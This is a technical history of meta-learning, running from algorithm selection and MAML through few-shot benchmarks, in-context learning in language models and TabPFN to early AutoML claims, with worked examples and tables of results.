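In *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, Rice (1975) asked how to choose the best algorithm for a given problem. His framework has a set of problems, a set of algorithms, a measure of how well each algorithm does on each problem, and features of the problems that are easy to compute. The aim is to find a rule that uses these features to select an algorithm that performs well on the problem. For example, a rule might pick a linear model for datasets with fewer than 500 examples and a random forest for larger ones. According to Smith-Miles (2008), machine-learning researchers began to treat algorithm selection as a learning task in the early 1990s and called it meta-learning, but they seldom took it beyond classification. A selection rule can only choose among existing algorithms, and someone has to find features that predict performance.

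Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), aimed to invent new learning methods. It starts from the claim that a small number of algorithms cannot capture the essence of learning, and that a learner needs many strategies for different contexts. In later slides, Schmidhuber (2017) describes the design as genetic programming applied recursively to itself. Programs at the bottom level solve tasks, programs at the next level modify those programs, and programs above them modify the modifiers. Each level multiplies the computation, so if evolution has to try 1,000 candidates per level, two levels take a million trials and three take a billion.

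Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* replaced the hierarchy with one recurrent network that could learn to change its own weight-changing algorithm. The paper presents this as a thought experiment showing that such a network is possible in theory.

Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier chose a more modest target in a 1990 report, *Learning a synaptic learning rule*. They chose the form of the rule for changing a connection themselves and left only its parameters to be learned. Many neurons shared the rule, which used only information available at the connection, as a biological rule would have to. They could fit the parameters with a genetic algorithm, as David Chalmers did the same year, or with gradient descent. In *On the Search for New Learning Rules for ANNs* (1995), they studied in theory and experiment how well a rule fitted on one set of tasks works on another,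 a central question in meta-learning.

In 1998 Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt edited *Learning to Learn*, which brought these lines of research together. Under their definition, an algorithm learns to learn if its performance on each task improves both with experience of that task and with the number of tasks. This definition is broader than the formula above, since it also covers multi-task learning when training on one task improves performance on the others.

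Jonathan Baxter, a contributor to the volume, had proved in 1995 why more tasks should help. Suppose that *n* tasks share an internal representation, such as the early layers of a network, and that each adds a small part of its own. The number of examples needed per task is then of the order of

$$m = a + \frac{b}{n},$$

where *a* reflects the complexity of the part that is specific to each task and *b* that of the shared representation. If *a* is 100 and *b* is 10,000, a task learned alone needs about 10,100 examples, while 100 tasks learned together need about 200 each. A new task needs only about 100, but this guarantee requires a number of earlier tasks of the order of *b*, here 10,000. It also requires that the new task come from the same distribution and that one representation suit all the tasks. Baxter's result says nothing in favour of an elaborate inner learner. A good shared representation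 is enough.

In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell trained a recurrent network that learned new tasks without changing its weights. At each step, the network received an input and the correct answer to the previous input, and had to predict the next answer. Each sequence came from a different quadratic function of two variables. Gradient descent adjusted the network's roughly 5,000 weights over many such sequences, whereas earlier evolutionary methods had been limited to much smaller models. After the team froze the weights, the network could learn a new quadratic function within a few dozen examples by storing information from them in its internal activity. However, that activity had to hold all the information about a task, and the learned method was suited only to functions like those in training. Language models that learn from examples in a prompt also keep their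 weights fixed.

### Few-shot classification

Schmidhuber (2020), who took part in meta-learning research, writes in his history *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn* that the topic became "hot" in the 2010s. Much of the new work was on few-shot classification, which means recognising new classes from a handful of labelled examples.

A task in this field is called an *N*-way *K*-shot episode, with *N* classes and *K* labelled examples of each. In a 5-way 1-shot episode, the learner might get a support set of one labelled photograph each of a piano, a fox, a bus, a mushroom and a lighthouse. It then has to classify a query set of, say, 75 other photographs from the same five classes, where random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

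The two usual benchmarks were Omniglot, with 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, and miniImageNet, with 600 small photographs in each of 100 classes. The standard split of miniImageNet uses 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. The 64 training classes yield 7.6 million different sets of five, so a program can generate a nearly unlimited number of new episodes, but they all reuse the same 64 classes.

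*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) introduced a network that learns by comparison. An embedding network turns each picture into a list of numbers. The prediction for a query *x* is an average of the support labels *yᵢ*, weighted by similarity:

$$\hat y=\sum_i a_i\,y_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(s(x,x_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(x,x_j))},$$

where *s* is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. The guiding idea was that one-shot learning is much easier for a network trained to do one-shot learning. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a detail this depends on. The program reassigns the labels at random between updates, so "class 3" may mean fox in one episode and bus in the next. The network therefore cannot memorise which label goes with which class and has to look at the support set. One drawback is that the computation grows with the size of the support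 set.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, simplified the comparison. They average the embeddings *f*(*x*) of each class's support set *S<sub>k</sub>* into a prototype and compare the query with the prototypes alone:

$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k} f(x_i),\qquad P(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2)}{\sum_j\exp(-\lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert^2)}.$$

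Suppose each embedding has two numbers. Two foxes lie at (0, 0) and (2, 0), so their prototype is (1, 0). Two buses lie at (3, 1) and (3, 3), so their prototype is (3, 2). A query at (2, 0.5) has a squared distance of 1.25 from the fox prototype and 3.25 from the bus prototype, so the model assigns it an 88% probability of being a fox. Training adjusts the embeddings to raise the probability of the correct class.

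On miniImageNet, prototypical networks reached 49.4% accuracy with one example per class and 68.2% with five, compared with 43.6% and 55.3% for matching networks. Some of the gain came from training on harder episodes, with 20 or 30 classes instead of the five used in testing. Snell and colleagues also found that squared Euclidean distance worked much better than cosine similarity.

### MAML

Comparing pictures works for classification but is hard to extend to problems such as controlling a robot. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the learned initialisation of Finn and colleagues, works with any model that trains by gradient descent. From the shared starting weights *θ*, the inner step adapts the model to task *i* using its support set:

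$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta).$$

The outer step changes the starting weights to lower the loss after adaptation, measured on the query sets:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}(\theta_i').$$

Consider a model with one weight and two tasks. On both training and test examples, task A has the loss ½*w*² and task B has the loss 4.5(*w* − 10)². The starting weight is 4, and the inner step size *α* is 0.1.

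| Task | Slope at 4 | Weight after inner step | Slope there | Effect of the start on the adapted weight | Outer gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 3.24 |
| B | −54 | 9.4 | −5.4 | 0.1 | −0.54 |

The fifth column gives the change in the adapted weight when the starting weight rises by one. The outer gradients add up to 2.7, so with *β* = 1 the starting weight moves from 4 to 1.3. Further updates bring it to 1. Multi-task training, which minimises the sum of the two losses directly, would settle at 9. After one inner step on each task, the total loss is 4.05 when the starting weight is 1 and 32.9 when it is 9. Task B is so steep that a single step nearly solves it from any starting weight, so the best start is close to the solution of task A.

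A first-order version of MAML leaves out the fifth column, which requires second derivatives. In this example, the outer gradient would then be 3.6 − 5.4 = −1.8, and the starting point would move in the wrong direction. On real networks, Finn and colleagues found hardly any difference in accuracy. In the 1-shot test on miniImageNet, the full method reached 48.7% and the first-order version 48.1%, and the first-order version needed about a third less computation time. With five examples per class, both reached just over 63%.

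### Ordinary pretraining as a rival

Finn and colleagues had compared MAML with a fine-tuned ordinary classifier that scored only 28.9% and 49.8%, figures they took from an earlier paper. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this baseline more fairly in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019). They trained a network to tell all the training classes apart, froze all but the last layer, and fitted a new last layer to each support set. A variant, Baseline++, classified by cosine similarity. The researchers trained the baselines and four meta-learners with the same network, optimiser and image distortions. One of the four, the relation network, learns its own measure of similarity.

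Using the same four-layer network as the meta-learners, the plain baseline reached 42.1% with one example per class and 62.5% with five. The distortions alone added about six and eight points, respectively. The table shows accuracy with five examples, including a test in which networks trained on miniImageNet had to recognise bird species.

| Method | miniImageNet, 4 layers (%) | miniImageNet, ResNet-18 (%) | miniImageNet to birds, ResNet-18 (%) |
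|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.5 | 74.3 | 65.6 |
| Baseline++ | 66.4 | 75.7 | 62.0 |
| Matching network | 63.5 | 68.9 | 53.1 |
| Prototypical network | 64.2 | 73.7 | 62.0 |
| MAML | 62.7 | 65.7 | 51.3 |
| Relation network | 66.6 | 69.8 | 57.7 |

In the last test, the plain baseline beat every meta-learner, although meta-learning is meant to help models adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Chen and colleagues think the meta-learners had learned to adapt only within one kind of data. MAML's accuracy improved considerably when it took 100 adaptation steps instead of a few.

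Meta-learning kept an advantage when there was only one example per class. When the networks trained and tested on birds, a ResNet-18 matching network reached 73.5% accuracy, against 65.5% for the baseline. On Omniglot the meta-learners scored 97% to 99% and the baselines about 95%. Chen and colleagues attribute the Omniglot gap to overfitting by the baselines, which trained without data augmentation. That explanation does not fit the bird result, because all methods used data augmentation on birds.

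Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) used an even simpler method in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*. They merged all the training tasks into one large classification problem, trained a 12-layer ResNet on it, froze the network and fitted a logistic regression to its output for each new task. With one example per class on miniImageNet, this method scored 62.0%, about level with the 62.6% of MetaOptNet, the best meta-learner of the same size. On tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark that keeps training and test classes in separate broad categories, it scored 69.7% to MetaOptNet's 66.0%. Training a second, identical network to imitate the first raised accuracy by two or three points. Networks trained without labels did almost as well as a supervised network of a similar kind.

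Tian and colleagues also tested their frozen network on Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues introduced in 2019. It combines ten image collections, including aircraft, fungi, traffic signs and sketches, and varies the number of classes and examples between episodes. They compared the network, trained only on ImageNet classes, with the best published result for each collection from seven methods and three architectures. The network beat that result on nine of the ten collections and averaged 68.0% against 60.9%. Using the best published result for each collection favoured the older methods, but the training recipes also differed, so the seven-point lead does not measure the effect of meta-learning alone.

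*Meta-Baseline* (2020) combined the two approaches by first training an ordinary classifier and then meta-learning on top of it. It was competitive with the leading methods, which suggests that most of their performance came from ordinary classifier training.

### Feature reuse and rapid learning

These results raised the question of what MAML had been learning. Its starting weights might allow rapid learning, with a few steps usefully changing the whole network, or they might already contain features that suit every task, leaving only the last layer to adjust. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* by freezing layers of a network trained with MAML. The last layer always has to adapt, because the labels change meaning between episodes.

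| Procedure on miniImageNet | 1-shot accuracy (%) | 5-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAML, all layers adapt | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| MAML, only the last layer adapts in testing | 46.3 | 61.0 |
| ANIL, only the last layer adapts in training and testing | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| NIL, no adaptation in testing | 48.0 | 62.2 |

ANIL stands for "almost no inner loop". NIL ("no inner loop") takes a network trained with ANIL, removes the last layer and compares queries with the support set by cosine similarity. All four procedures are about equally accurate with one example per class, and with five, freezing lowers accuracy by at most two points. MAML's success on this benchmark therefore came mainly from reusing features. Each training step was also 1.7 times as fast with ANIL as with MAML.

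The same paper contains evidence against ordinary pretraining. Raghu and colleagues used NIL's cosine comparison to test features from several kinds of training. With one example per class, features from MAML reached 48.4% accuracy, while features from an ordinary classifier reached only 39.7%, not far above the 32.9% of an untrained network. Tian and colleagues got 55.3% from an ordinary classifier that also had four layers, but their network had more filters, and they used logistic regression and image distortions. The two versions of "ordinary pretraining" differed by more than 15 points, several times the gap between most of the meta-learning methods. As with architecture search, researchers can easily credit a method with the effects of its training recipe.

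Feature reuse may also be a weakness. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, a variant of MAML that does the opposite of ANIL by freezing the last layer and adapting the rest. BOIL did better than MAML and ANIL when the test data differed from the training data, which fits the poor results on birds.

### Task diversity

Defenders of meta-learning reply that benchmarks such as miniImageNet contain too little variety. If all tasks are similar, one fixed set of features can work for all of them, and the benchmark cannot reveal any advantage of learning to adapt. Tian and colleagues' result on Meta-Dataset does not resolve this question, because the test tasks were varied but the training data came from ImageNet alone.

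Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, tested the argument on 21 benchmarks. They used the same architecture and optimiser for MAML and ordinary pretraining, and trained every model until it stopped improving. To measure diversity, they described each task by how strongly each weight of a fixed network affected its predictions, then averaged the distance between pairs of tasks. MiniImageNet scored 0.12 and Meta-Dataset 0.17. They divided the benchmarks at 0.146, roughly the average, and measured each difference in accuracy as an effect size:

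$$d=\frac{\text{mean accuracy of pretraining}-\text{mean accuracy of MAML}}{\text{standard deviation across tasks}}.$$

| Benchmarks | Pretraining better | MAML better | No clear difference | Average *d* where they differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | 20 | 19 | 1 | +0.09 |
| High diversity | 6 | 18 | 18 | −0.11 |

The effect favors MAML, as the defenders argue, but it is tiny. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a *d* of −0.11 means that MAML would do better than pretraining on about 53% of randomly paired tasks. The 42 comparisons on diverse benchmarks are also not independent, because 16 use a single dataset with networks of different widths, and each MAML model is counted twice, once with five adaptation steps and once with ten.

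Diversity also explains little of the variation between datasets. MAML's largest advantages, with *d* as low as −1.0, came on aircraft and birds, but pretraining had equally large advantages on flowers and textures, and all four datasets count as low in diversity. On Meta-Dataset itself, *d* stayed between +0.08 and −0.13. Low diversity may have hidden a small benefit of MAML, but it cannot explain the strength of ordinary pretraining. Miranda and colleagues add that MAML remains harder to train because it needs more memory.

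Researchers have not settled the comparison. *Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025) revisits it for classification without labels, and *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) questions the assumptions behind pretraining.

Conflict between tasks seems to be a better guide than diversity to where meta-learning helps. Tian and colleagues point out that the classes in few-shot benchmarks are mutually exclusive, and a picture of a fox belongs to the same class in every episode. All the tasks can therefore be combined into one big classification problem, which ordinary training handles well. This doesn't work for the sine-wave tasks, because the same input has a different answer in each one.

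Tasks in reinforcement learning often conflict in the same way. Finn and colleagues trained simulated robots to run forwards in some tasks and backwards in others. Starting from MAML's weights, the robots adapted to a new direction or speed within a few gradient steps, while ordinary pretraining was in some cases worse than random starting weights. Raghu and colleagues found that ANIL, which adapts only the last layer, did at least as well as MAML on three such sets of tasks, so the whole network did not need to adapt. The benefit came from meta-learning's outer objective, which trains the features for performance after adaptation.

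## How in-context learning displaced explicit meta-learning

Researchers trained the meta-learners of the 2010s on purpose-built episodes. Large language models can also learn a task from a few examples, although the first of them were not trained on such episodes.

### Pretraining as an outer loop

Given the text "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model such as GPT-3 continues with "dog". The prompt does not mention translation, and the model's weights do not change. If the examples were "maison → MAISON, chat → CHAT", the right continuation for the same query would be "CHIEN". The model has to infer the task from the examples. This ability is called in-context learning.

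Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, described this as meta-learning with two loops. Pretraining adjusts the weights *φ* to predict each token *x<sub>t</sub>* of a document from the tokens before it:

$$\min_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{documents}}\Bigl[-\sum_t \log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\varphi)\Bigr].$$

This resembles the formula for meta-learning. Each document acts as a task, with the text so far as the training examples and the next token as the test. Gradient descent on *φ* is the outer loop, and the forward pass is the inner loop. The network stores what it learns from the text in its activations, as in Hochreiter's recurrent learner.

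Pretraining only partly resembles explicit meta-learning. Nobody chose the tasks, though Brown and colleagues suggest that a large body of text contains a "natural" broad distribution of them. Nor was the loss designed to reward fast adaptation. It counts every token equally, and a model can also lower it by memorising facts. Brown and colleagues also did not separate training tasks from test tasks, so GPT-3 may sometimes recognise a task it already knows instead of learning a new one. They think it must have learned translation during pretraining but may learn to use a made-up word from the prompt. They call both cases "meta-learning".

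### Regression in a prompt

Mathematical tasks make it easier to tell learning from recognition. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a Transformer with 9.5 million weights on prompts of the form *x*₁, *f*(*x*₁), *x*₂, *f*(*x*₂) and so on. Each prompt used a new random linear function of 20 numbers, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it.

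Least squares, the standard formula for fitting a linear function, recovers the function exactly from 20 examples. The Transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the best match among the 32 million functions the network saw in training would give an error of about 0.2. The network did about as well when it trained on only 10,000 functions.

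Other Transformers learned small decision trees from 100 examples and did better than standard tree-fitting methods. But the Transformers had an advantage because they had trained on trees from the same distribution.

### Attention as gradient descent

A Transformer could solve such problems by running gradient descent inside its layers. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how one attention layer can take one step. Starting from zero weights, a gradient step of size *η* on the squared error of *N* examples leads to this prediction for a query *x*<sub>q</sub>:

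$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{q}}).$$

Attention without its usual softmax computes a sum of values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and the query. If the keys are the inputs *x<sub>i</sub>*, the values are the labels *y<sub>i</sub>* and the output is scaled by *η*/*N*, the two calculations are identical.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and *η* is 0.2. Gradient descent moves the slope from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1 and predicts 3. Attention computes 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 3. The layer then subtracts its predictions for the two examples from their labels, which leaves 1 and 2. A second layer repeats the calculation on these remainders and raises the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6.

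When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on random regression tasks, its weights matched the construction, apart from a harmless rescaling. Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent by learning to correct for the curvature of the loss. The team expected these results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in full Transformers.

Later theory added other algorithms. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best single linear layer takes a preconditioned gradient step, which rescales the gradient differently in different directions. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives weights with which linear attention computes the least-squares solution directly. A Transformer can therefore implement several algorithms, and constructing weights for one does not show that a trained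 model uses it.

### Objections for real language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the gradient-descent account to GPT models and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, disputed this, pointing out that the regression experiments had trained Transformers explicitly to learn in context, while language models only learn to predict text.

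They also compared von Oswald's construction with LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. At that model's size, the construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but far fewer of LLaMA's entries are even close to zero. This is weak evidence against the construction, because von Oswald and colleagues had noted that many other matrices have the same product and give the same result. A better objection is that the scaling factor *η*/*N* has to change with the number of examples, and the construction does not explain how a model would adjust it.

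The order of the examples is also a problem for the account, because it affects language models' answers, while gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues confirmed this difference by giving LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders. In-context learning therefore can't be exactly equivalent to ordinary batch gradient descent, though it may still resemble it in some ways.

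Language models can do regression from a prompt. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 matched or slightly beat standard Bayesian regression. It also did better on the last of several tasks in one prompt than on the first, apparently because the earlier tasks had changed its prior. Within a single prompt, GPT-3 thus met Thrun and Pratt's definition of learning to learn.

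How in-context learning works remains uncertain. *Learning without training* (2025) treats it as unsettled whether in-context learning is real few-shot learning or a way of steering the model towards a task it already knows. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, also calls how it works an open question.

### The data that produce it

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied which properties of training data make in-context learning appear. They trained Transformers on sequences of eight labelled Omniglot characters followed by a ninth to classify. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels. The test used two new characters with arbitrary labels, so the network could learn those labels only from the sequence.

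In-context learning appeared only when the data both contained many rare characters and was "bursty", meaning that the character to classify often appeared several times in the same sequence. It grew stronger when a character could have different labels in different sequences. Text has similar properties, since a rare name tends to recur within one article and many words have several meanings.

The same changes made the networks worse at memorising labels. They could both learn in context and memorise labels only when some characters were much more common than others, roughly as words are in natural language. Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn in context from these data. Hochreiter's recurrent network had learned in context, but its training required it to adapt to each new function.

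In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) returned to linear functions and varied the diversity of the training tasks. With little diversity, the Transformers learned in context only on functions like those in training. Above a certain level of diversity, they switched to a solution that worked for all linear functions. A model that learns in context can therefore still fail on unfamiliar tasks, just as the few-shot classifiers failed on birds.

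Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the error of a simplified Transformer into two parts. The first is the gap between the model and the best possible predictor, and they prove an upper bound on it that depends on the number and length of the training prompts. The second is the uncertainty that even the best predictor would have. Uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so a few examples are enough to identify a familiar type. The rest of the uncertainty depends on the difficulty of the task itself.

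### Why explicit methods lost ground

MAML and prototypical networks need a collection of related tasks for meta-training, and a model meta-trained on photographs cannot translate French. A language model can attempt any task that fits in a prompt, and users can describe the task in words as well as by example. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that people can therefore try new tasks without collecting much data, paying for fine-tuning or having specialist skills.

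Pretraining also did not require anyone to build a set of tasks. This advantage has since shrunk, because developers now train language models further on large collections of tasks.

Brown and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 175 billion weights on 42 benchmarks and found that accuracy rose faster with model size when the prompt included examples. On TriviaQA, a quiz, the largest model answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many, which beat the best fine-tuned models.

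GPT-3 was still worse than fine-tuned models on many other tasks. It did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its prompts had room for only about 10 to 100 examples, and the model had to process them again for each new query unless the software stored the intermediate results. In-context learning became popular before it was the most accurate method, because it was convenient and improved with scale.

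### Deliberate meta-training in reinforcement learning

Text contains few records of an agent trying actions and seeing the rewards, so reinforcement learning researchers continued to build sets of tasks. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network whose inputs include its own past actions and rewards. The network keeps its activations between episodes of the same task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights over many tasks, while the network learns quickly within each task through changes in its activations.

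Suppose each task consists of ten plays on two slot machines. One machine, chosen at random for each task, always pays 1, and the other never pays. On average, a network that forgets everything after each play wins 5, while a network that remembers can win 9.5 by trying one machine and switching if it loses. Training favours the second strategy because the outer objective is the total reward over all ten plays. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the network learns to explore without a separate reward for exploration.

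The same survey traces this line of work to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023), which uses a Transformer as its memory and was trained on a vast range of simulated three-dimensional tasks. It can adapt to many new tasks within a few attempts.

### TabPFN

The other clear success of deliberate meta-training is in predicting one column of a table from the others, such as a diagnosis from blood tests. The usual tools were gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Instead of fitting such a model to each table, TabPFN makes predictions in a single pass through a trained Transformer whose weights stay fixed. The user supplies the labelled rows along with the rows to predict.

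Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe its training. A program generates about 100 million artificial tables. For each one, it draws a random graph of causes and effects, feeds random noise into the starting nodes and passes the values along the edges. The edges apply small neural networks, decision trees or other functions, and add more noise. The program picks some nodes as columns and one as the target, and may then add complications such as missing values. Finally, it hides the target in some rows, and the Transformer learns to predict the hidden values from the rest of the table:

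$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{tables}}\bigl[-\log q_\theta(y_{\text{test}}\mid x_{\text{test}},D_{\text{train}})\bigr].$$

The Bayesian prediction achieves the lowest possible loss. It averages over every process that could have generated the table, weighted by how well each fits the labelled rows. Suppose that the label copies column A in half of the artificial tables and column B in the other half, and that 10% of labels are wrong. The only labelled row has different values in A and B, and its label matches A. The probability that A is the right column is then 90%. If the next row has "yes" in A and "no" in B, the probability that its label is "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Without being programmed with Bayes' rule, a network trained on enough such tables learns to output about 82%.

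Training TabPFN took two weeks on eight consumer GPUs. Hollmann and colleagues then tested it on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. CatBoost is a leading program for boosted trees.

| Test | TabPFN, default | CatBoost, default | TabPFN, tuned | CatBoost, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (29 datasets) | 0.939 | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.822 |
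| Predicting numbers (28 datasets) | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.968 | 0.875 |

On classification, the default TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and outperformed every method that was tuned for four hours, making it 5,140 times faster. That ratio excludes TabPFN's one-time, two-week training, and TabPFN used a GPU in addition to the CPUs that all methods used. The rescaling can also make small differences in accuracy look large. TabPFN was slower at single predictions, taking 0.2 seconds compared with 0.0002 for CatBoost.

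Newer versions accept much larger tables. The figures are from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the company that now develops the model.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2023) | 1,000 | 100 | 26 |
| Version 2 (January 2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 |
| Version 2.5 (November 2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 |
| Version 3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 to 58 |
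| Version 3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 |

*TabPFN-2.5* (2025) also introduced a way to convert the model into a small network or a set of decision trees that predicts much faster. Amazon and others have adopted TabPFN's approach, and Amazon's *Mitra-v2* (2026) is also trained on artificial tables.

Version 3.5 ranks first on several benchmarks, but Prior Labs reports that tuned ordinary networks remain better on very large tables and on predictions for later dates or unseen groups, such as a new hospital. Version 3 showed a similar limit on hospital data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), version 3 scored 0.842 on a small diabetes dataset, against 0.828 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost, but on eICU, a collection of intensive-care records, it scored 0.759 against XGBoost's 0.792. In *TabBioMed*, Ioannidis (2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical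 datasets. Models like TabPFN were the most accurate as a group, but trees and tuned networks often did better when time or computation was limited.

### An end or a success under another name

Meta-learning has arguably ended as a separate approach. Ordinary pretraining on text made special methods such as MAML unnecessary for most language tasks, even though its loss has no explicit term for adaptation. Some of what looks like learning from a prompt may be the model recognizing tasks from its training data. If so, this resembles few-shot classification, where good general features produced results that researchers had credited to learning to learn.

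The opposing view is that in-context learning kept the two-level idea of meta-learning and replaced only its early algorithms. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the inner learner can have a different learning rate, update procedure and biases from the gradient descent that produced it. For example, Garg and colleagues' Transformers fit a new linear function from 40 examples after training on millions of other functions. Hochreiter's network had already learned in much the same way.

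The second view is clearly right about RL² and TabPFN, which have a chosen distribution of tasks, an inner learner and an outer objective. It is only partly right about language models, because their task distribution comes from the training text and wasn't chosen, and nobody knows how much of the inner loop is new learning.

Even with TabPFN, people still help design the learning algorithm, but they do it by writing the program that generates its training tasks rather than the algorithm itself. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that TabPFN's uncertainty estimates depend closely on these human-designed artificial tables. For version 3.5, Prior Labs changed the tables to include more columns, more categories and separate groups of rows, all of which earlier models were known to handle poorly.

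## AutoML tools, and the claim that they would replace experts

TabPFN was designed to fit a good model to a table of data with little help from an expert, as AutoML tools had been doing for a decade. Between 2017 and 2020, companies, journalists and market analysts made much larger claims for this kind of automation, and some gave dates by which those claims would come true.

### The claims of 2017 to 2020

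On 17 May 2017 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented the company's architecture search to software developers under the name AutoML. He wrote in Google's *Making AI work for everyone* that it showed "it's possible for neural nets to design neural nets". Only "a few PhDs" could design new networks at the time, and he hoped that in three to five years AutoML would let hundreds of thousands of developers do so for their particular needs.

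The inventors, Le and Zoph (2017), were more cautious. In *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, posted the same day, they claimed only that their search matched expert designs on two benchmarks, and hoped it would one day serve non-experts. *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*, in MIT Technology Review, reports that they laughed when its reporter asked whether they were putting themselves out of a job.

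Headlines went further. In *The New York Times*, Cade Metz's *Building A.I. that can build A.I.* (2017) suggested that Google might soon "partly take the humans out of building the A.I. systems". A month later the supercomputing site TOP500 ran Feldman's *Google's Automated AI Tool Surpasses Human Experts* (2017). Feldman's claim is easy to check because it is about test scores, while the accuracy of Metz's depends on how much "partly" covers.

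Gartner (2017), a market research firm, forecast that software would automate more than 40% of data science tasks by 2020. It also expected "citizen data scientists", who build models but mainly do other work, to produce more advanced analysis than professionals by 2019. Gartner's announcement doesn't include a list of tasks or a measure of "advanced analysis", which would be needed to check the forecasts. Gartner added that every advanced project would still need at least one or two data scientists.

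In January 2018 Google turned its research into a product, *Cloud AutoML*. The company promised that businesses "with limited ML expertise" could use it to build high-quality models of their own, ready for production in as little as a day.

At a Google event in March 2018, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research group, said that the company might in future replace machine-learning expertise with 100 times as much computing power, and gave architecture search as his example. According to Hart's *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018*, he asked another audience whether one could "get the human out of the loop for solving every new problem". He guessed that 10,000 organisations used machine learning in their products and that 10 million had suitable data. His suggestion can be tested by checking whether a program with enough computing power and no specialist does about as well on a new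 problem as a specialist would.

Erickson, Mueller and colleagues at Amazon (2020) reported in *AutoGluon-Tabular* that their free tool beat 99% of the data scientists in two popular competitions after four hours of training.

Li and Talwalkar (2018), in *What is neural architecture search?*, had already judged that architecture search was not ready for wide use, because it still started from human designs and did no better than careful tuning of existing networks.

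### Choosing an algorithm and its settings together

Most AutoML tools for tables do not search for architectures. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, stated the problem that many of them solve. A user has several learning algorithms, and each algorithm *A*<sup>(*j*)</sup> has its own space of hyperparameters *Λ*<sup>(*j*)</sup>. Using cross-validation on *k* parts of the data, the tool looks for

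$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}}\in\arg\min_{A^{(j)}\in\mathcal{A},\;\lambda\in\Lambda^{(j)}}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}L\bigl(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\,D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\,D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\bigr),$$

the algorithm and settings with the lowest average validation error. Thornton and colleagues called this combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, or CASH.

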